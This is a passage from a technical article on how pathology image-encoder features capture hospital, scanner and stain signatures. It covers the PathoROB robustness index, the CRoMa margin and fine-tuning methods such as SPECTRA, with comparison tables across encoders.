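| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 78.6% | 95.7% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 72.7% | 93.2% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, and even its features identified the center far more accurately than the cancer type. An encoder that had learned nothing would still have an index of about 1, because randomly chosen neighbors in this dataset would match a patch's cancer type 21% of the time and its center equally often.

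De Jong and colleagues tested whether center similarity causes mistakes by predicting each patch's cancer type from a majority vote of its neighbors. When the prediction was wrong, they checked which centers had supplied the neighbors of the predicted type. They limited this to breast and colon cancer, which all five centers had supplied, so 20% of those neighbors should come from the patch's own center if centers didn't matter. The share was higher for every encoder, and over 95% for Phikon-v2's closest neighbors.

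This is good evidence that center similarity misleads a classifier based on neighbors. Developers more often train a linear classifier or a small network, which can learn to ignore some features. de Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression, a linear classifier, also tended to fail on the patches where center similarity had misled the neighbor-based classifier. This is weaker evidence that center similarity misleads logistic regression, because an ambiguous patch is hard for any classifier.

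### When the hospital gives away the diagnosis

In a second experiment, Kömen and colleagues deliberately made the hospital a misleading clue. They trained each linear classifier on 30,000 patches to detect tumor in lymph nodes. In the balanced training set, Radboud and Utrecht each supplied equal numbers of tumor and healthy patches. In the most extreme one, all the tumor patches came from Radboud and all the healthy patches from Utrecht. The test patches had the opposite arrangement, so a classifier that relied only on the hospital would get every one wrong.

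Accuracy was above 90% after balanced training but fell below 50% after the most extreme training, and below 20% for some encoders. It had already dropped clearly when 83% of the tumor patches came from Radboud. Stain normalization helped most after heavily biased training, but in the extreme case accuracy was still worse than guessing.

Newer encoders such as UNI and Virchow were somewhat more robust to partial bias than older ones, although newer encoders' features generally revealed the hospital more clearly. The damage from hospital information therefore depends on how much of it the features contain, but also on how easily a classifier can find the tumor features and whether the training data link hospital and diagnosis.

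### PathoROB and the redefined index

Members of both teams then built PathoROB, a public benchmark for measuring this kind of robustness. It has three parts:

- Camelyon, with tumor and healthy lymph-node tissue
- TCGA, with several cancer types from several centers
- Tolkach-ESCA, with six kinds of esophageal tissue from three patient collections

Together they cover 28 tissue classes and 34 medical centers, according to Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*.

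PathoROB keeps the name "Robustness Index" but changes the formula. Grisi and colleagues give the new version as

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbors with the same tissue class from another center, and OS counts neighbors with another tissue class from the same center. The formula excludes neighbors that match in both respects or in neither, because they don't show whether tissue class or center has the stronger influence. It also excludes patches from the same slide. The number of neighbors now depends on the dataset and is 11 for Camelyon.

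The new index runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 means the two kinds of informative neighbor are equally common. In the earlier example, encoder X scores 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 and encoder Y scores 5/(5 + 1) = 0.83. Encoder Z has no informative neighbors for this patch, so the patch doesn't count toward its score. A score of 0.9 is good on the new PathoROB index but was poor on the 2025 index.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models in PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that models pretrained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). PathoROB also combined stain normalization with batch correction, which adjusts the features after encoding to remove systematic differences between medical centers, but the combination did not eliminate the drops in performance across centers.

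Filiot and colleagues conclude that correcting features after the encoder produces them can only partly remove the shift between scanners. In the encoder H-Optimus-0, they found that matching a patch across scanners worked well only in the last few layers. After they fine-tuned the encoder, matching reached the same quality about eight layers earlier and ended higher. When they plotted the encoder's features for the same tissue on seven scanners, each scanner seemed mainly to shift the whole cloud of points, which should be easy to undo. But the plot shows only two dimensions, so it could easily hide the part of the shift that such a correction would miss.

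### Measuring distances instead of counting

The new index discards a lot of data. On Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues found that only 10 to 46% of patches had an informative neighbor, depending on the encoder, so the scores of two encoders can describe different patches. Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), gives every patch a score. It finds the five nearest patches of each informative kind, however far away they are, and compares their average distances:

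margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Suppose a tumor patch lies at an average distance of 0.30 from the five nearest tumor patches from another hospital and 0.20 from the five nearest healthy patches from its own hospital. The margin is (0.20 − 0.30)/(0.20 + 0.30) = −0.2, so the hospital matters more than the tumor for this patch. A margin of +0.2 would mean that the healthy patches were 1.5 times as far away as the tumor patches.

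The table shows results on Camelyon for seven of the 20 pathology encoders, plus DINOv2-B, which was pretrained only on ordinary photographs.

| Encoder | Slides in pretraining | PathoROB index | Patches that count in the index | Median margin | Patches with a margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.806 | 31.4% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| GenBio-PathFM | about 177,000 | 0.842 | 38.3% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
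| H-optimus-1 | over 1 million | 0.664 | 17.2% | 0.08 | 21.9% |
| UNI2-h | over 350,000 | 0.515 | 13.0% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.108 | 9.6% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | about 58,000 | 0.019 | 16.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | over 1 million | 0.013 | 12.1% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B | none | 0.561 | 68.0% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

More pretraining doesn't guarantee robustness. Hibou-L has the lowest margin even though it was pretrained on over a million slides. DINOv2-B does better than UNI on both measures without any pretraining on pathology slides. It was worse than UNI at telling tumor from healthy tissue (91.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 98.2%), but it was also worse at identifying the hospital. Pretraining on slides can evidently strengthen information about both the tissue and the hospital, and sometimes it strengthens the hospital information more.

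The margin adds little as a way to rank encoders. Its ranking has a correlation of 0.95 with the index's, and both follow almost directly from how accurately the features identify the hospital. The margin is more useful for finding weak spots within one encoder. Even for the best encoders, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin in all three datasets.

Grisi and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which hospital and diagnosis gradually become linked during training. Encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 at the training hospitals and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones. The margin is therefore a useful warning for a developer whose cancer cases come mostly from one hospital. The experiment doesn't show that the margin predicts errors when the training data are balanced.

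### Fine-tuning on matched tissue

Two studies from 2026 tried to make the encoders themselves more robust. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduced SPECTRA, which trains on PLISM, the dataset of neighboring tissue sections colored with 13 stains and imaged on seven scanners. SPECTRA needs no diagnostic labels. Each training step works as follows.

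1. Pick two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 locations in the tissue.
2. Run all 1,800 patches through the encoder.
3. For each patch, compare its features with those of the 900 patches from the other combination. Only one of these shows the same location.
4. Adjust the encoder to bring the matching patches closer together and push the others away.

Leaving out some extra weights for tissue type, the loss for location i is

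−log [exp(s_ii/0.07) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/0.07)]

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between the patch at location i and the candidate at location j. The loss is low when the true match is clearly the most similar. Dividing by 0.07 makes small differences count, so a candidate whose similarity is 0.2 higher than another's gets 17 times its weight. All 900 candidates share the same stain and scanner, so the encoder can't find the match by general color and has to use the tissue.

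SPECTRA keeps the encoder's original weights fixed and trains additions to them that total less than 5% of the encoder's size. It improved the index of all seven encoders tested. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders with a different method and raised the average index from 0.72 to 0.87. The table gives PathoROB indices averaged over its three datasets. The starting values come from the SPECTRA study, except Prov-GigaPath's.

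| Encoder | Before | After SPECTRA | After the method of Filiot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | – |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | – | 0.885 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.917 |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | – |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.918 |

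SPECTRA's gains range from 0.048 for Virchow2 to 0.366 for Phikon-v2. They are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same index to choose which version of each encoder to keep. Filiot and colleagues' gains are hard to interpret because, according to the SPECTRA study, their preprint doesn't specify the training data, the loss or how they built the training pairs.

The index can rise substantially while accuracy rises only slightly. On Camelyon, SPECTRA raised Phikon-v2's index from 0.023 to 0.775, but nearest-neighbor accuracy at separating tumor from healthy tissue rose only from 95.5% to 96.5%. The nearest-neighbor classifier can use neighbors from a patch's own hospital, so the encoder could do well before fine-tuning without matching tumors across hospitals.

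Results on other tasks were mostly positive. Across 38 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations, SPECTRA raised every encoder's average AUC by 0.009 to 0.038. It also slightly improved the prediction of gene activity from tissue images. But predicted probabilities became less reliable for four of the seven encoders. On a test with 32 classes drawn from TCGA, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons (seven encoders with three kinds of classifier), by 5 points on average.

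The TCGA result has two possible explanations. Each source-site code in TCGA belongs to one combination of institution and cancer type, so an encoder that recognizes the source can use it to infer the cancer type. Losing this shortcut would lower the score without making the encoder worse. Fine-tuning could also have removed useful information about the tissue. Testing the same cancer types at institutions that supplied no training slides would help distinguish the two explanations.

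The 43% improvement in overall performance that Filiot and colleagues report is the average reduction in each encoder's summed leaderboard ranks. Scores changed much less. On 63 slide-level tasks, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100, and all ten encoders improved. Gene prediction improved for nine of the ten, from an average correlation of 0.398 to 0.411. On patch-level tests, the combined rank improved for eight encoders, stayed the same for one and worsened for one.

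### Real scans or synthetic colors?

The SPECTRA study didn't train the same encoders on artificially recolored patches, so its success doesn't show that real scans are better than synthetic stain changes. The study also can't separate the effect of stain from that of scanner, because with ten stains and five scanners in training, 73% of the possible pairs differ in both.

Real pairs include scanner effects other than color, but one laboratory stained all of PLISM's tissue. Patches with different stains also don't show exactly the same cells, so the encoder may learn to ignore real differences between them. Synthetic recoloring keeps every cell in place and can cover colors that no one has scanned.

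Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained a similar small addition to the encoder with strong image augmentations instead of real pairs. The adapted features showed fewer signs of which dataset a patch came from, but the researchers say only that the features "may" be more robust. The result suggests that real pairs aren't essential for reducing such signs, though strong augmentations can change more than color.

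A fair comparison would train the same encoder separately on recolored copies of one scan, on pairs that differ only in scanner, and on pairs that differ in both stain and scanner. The closest evidence is a small experiment by Ochi and colleagues, in which HED jitter did about as well as pretraining on PLISM.

These studies also measure the encoders, not how much a classifier built on them would gain from stain perturbation. The earlier results for CLIP suggest that the gain can be small but real. Pretraining has therefore made stain perturbation less important for accuracy, but developers can't assume it is unnecessary, because the features still contain hospital information.

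### What a hospital's signature contains

Staining, scanning, tissue processing and patients can all help a classifier identify the hospital, and how much each contributes varies between datasets. When Filiot and colleagues plotted Phikon-v2's features for the five Camelyon centers, the three centers that shared a scanner clustered together, while Utrecht and LabPON formed separate clusters. Much of the apparent hospital difference in Camelyon may therefore be a scanner difference. TCGA digitized its slides through a central program, so scanners probably explain less of the difference between hospitals there, and staining and tissue processing explain more.

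Some of the signature isn't specific to hospitals. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven encoders on patches from nine prostate biopsies, all from Radboud and each from a different patient. The encoders' features identified which slide a patch came from 81 to 90% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Day-to-day variation in staining and differences in patients' tissue could both contribute. When a study compares two hospitals with a limited number of slides each, part of the apparent hospital signature may therefore come from differences between individual slides.

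The same experiment shows that a strong signature needn't cause errors. HistoEncoder, which was pretrained on prostate tissue, was the most accurate both at identifying the slide (90.3%) and at grading cancer on slides left out of training (59.7%). Virchow2 was less accurate at identifying the slide (81.0%) but tied for last in grading (47.2%). With nine slides, these differences in grading are uncertain, but they are the opposite of what one would expect if slide information were the main cause of mistakes.

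Removing the signature could do harm. De Jong and colleagues point out that patients differ between hospitals, so features that identify the hospital probably overlap with medically relevant ones. For example, if one hospital treats more advanced cancers, removing the features that distinguish it from other hospitals may also remove some information about stage.

The rankings also conflict with more controlled tests. Virchow2 beats UNI2-h on both versions of the index and on the margin, but UNI2-h did better in Schoenpflug and colleagues' simulated staining test. Among whole-slide encoders, Grisi and colleagues found a positive median margin for PRISM and a negative one for TITAN on prostate biopsies from two centers, but TITAN was more robust than PRISM in Chai and colleagues' rescanning experiment.

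These results can all be correct because the tests measure different things. The index and the margin give equal weight to any difference between centers, including ones that a trained classifier would ignore. Simulated-staining tests change only color and measure the effect on a trained classifier. The tests also used different organs and diagnoses. If hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, a developer has good reason to choose an encoder with a high margin. Testing a particular classifier on recolored or restained slides is a better way to find out whether it will withstand a new laboratory's stain.
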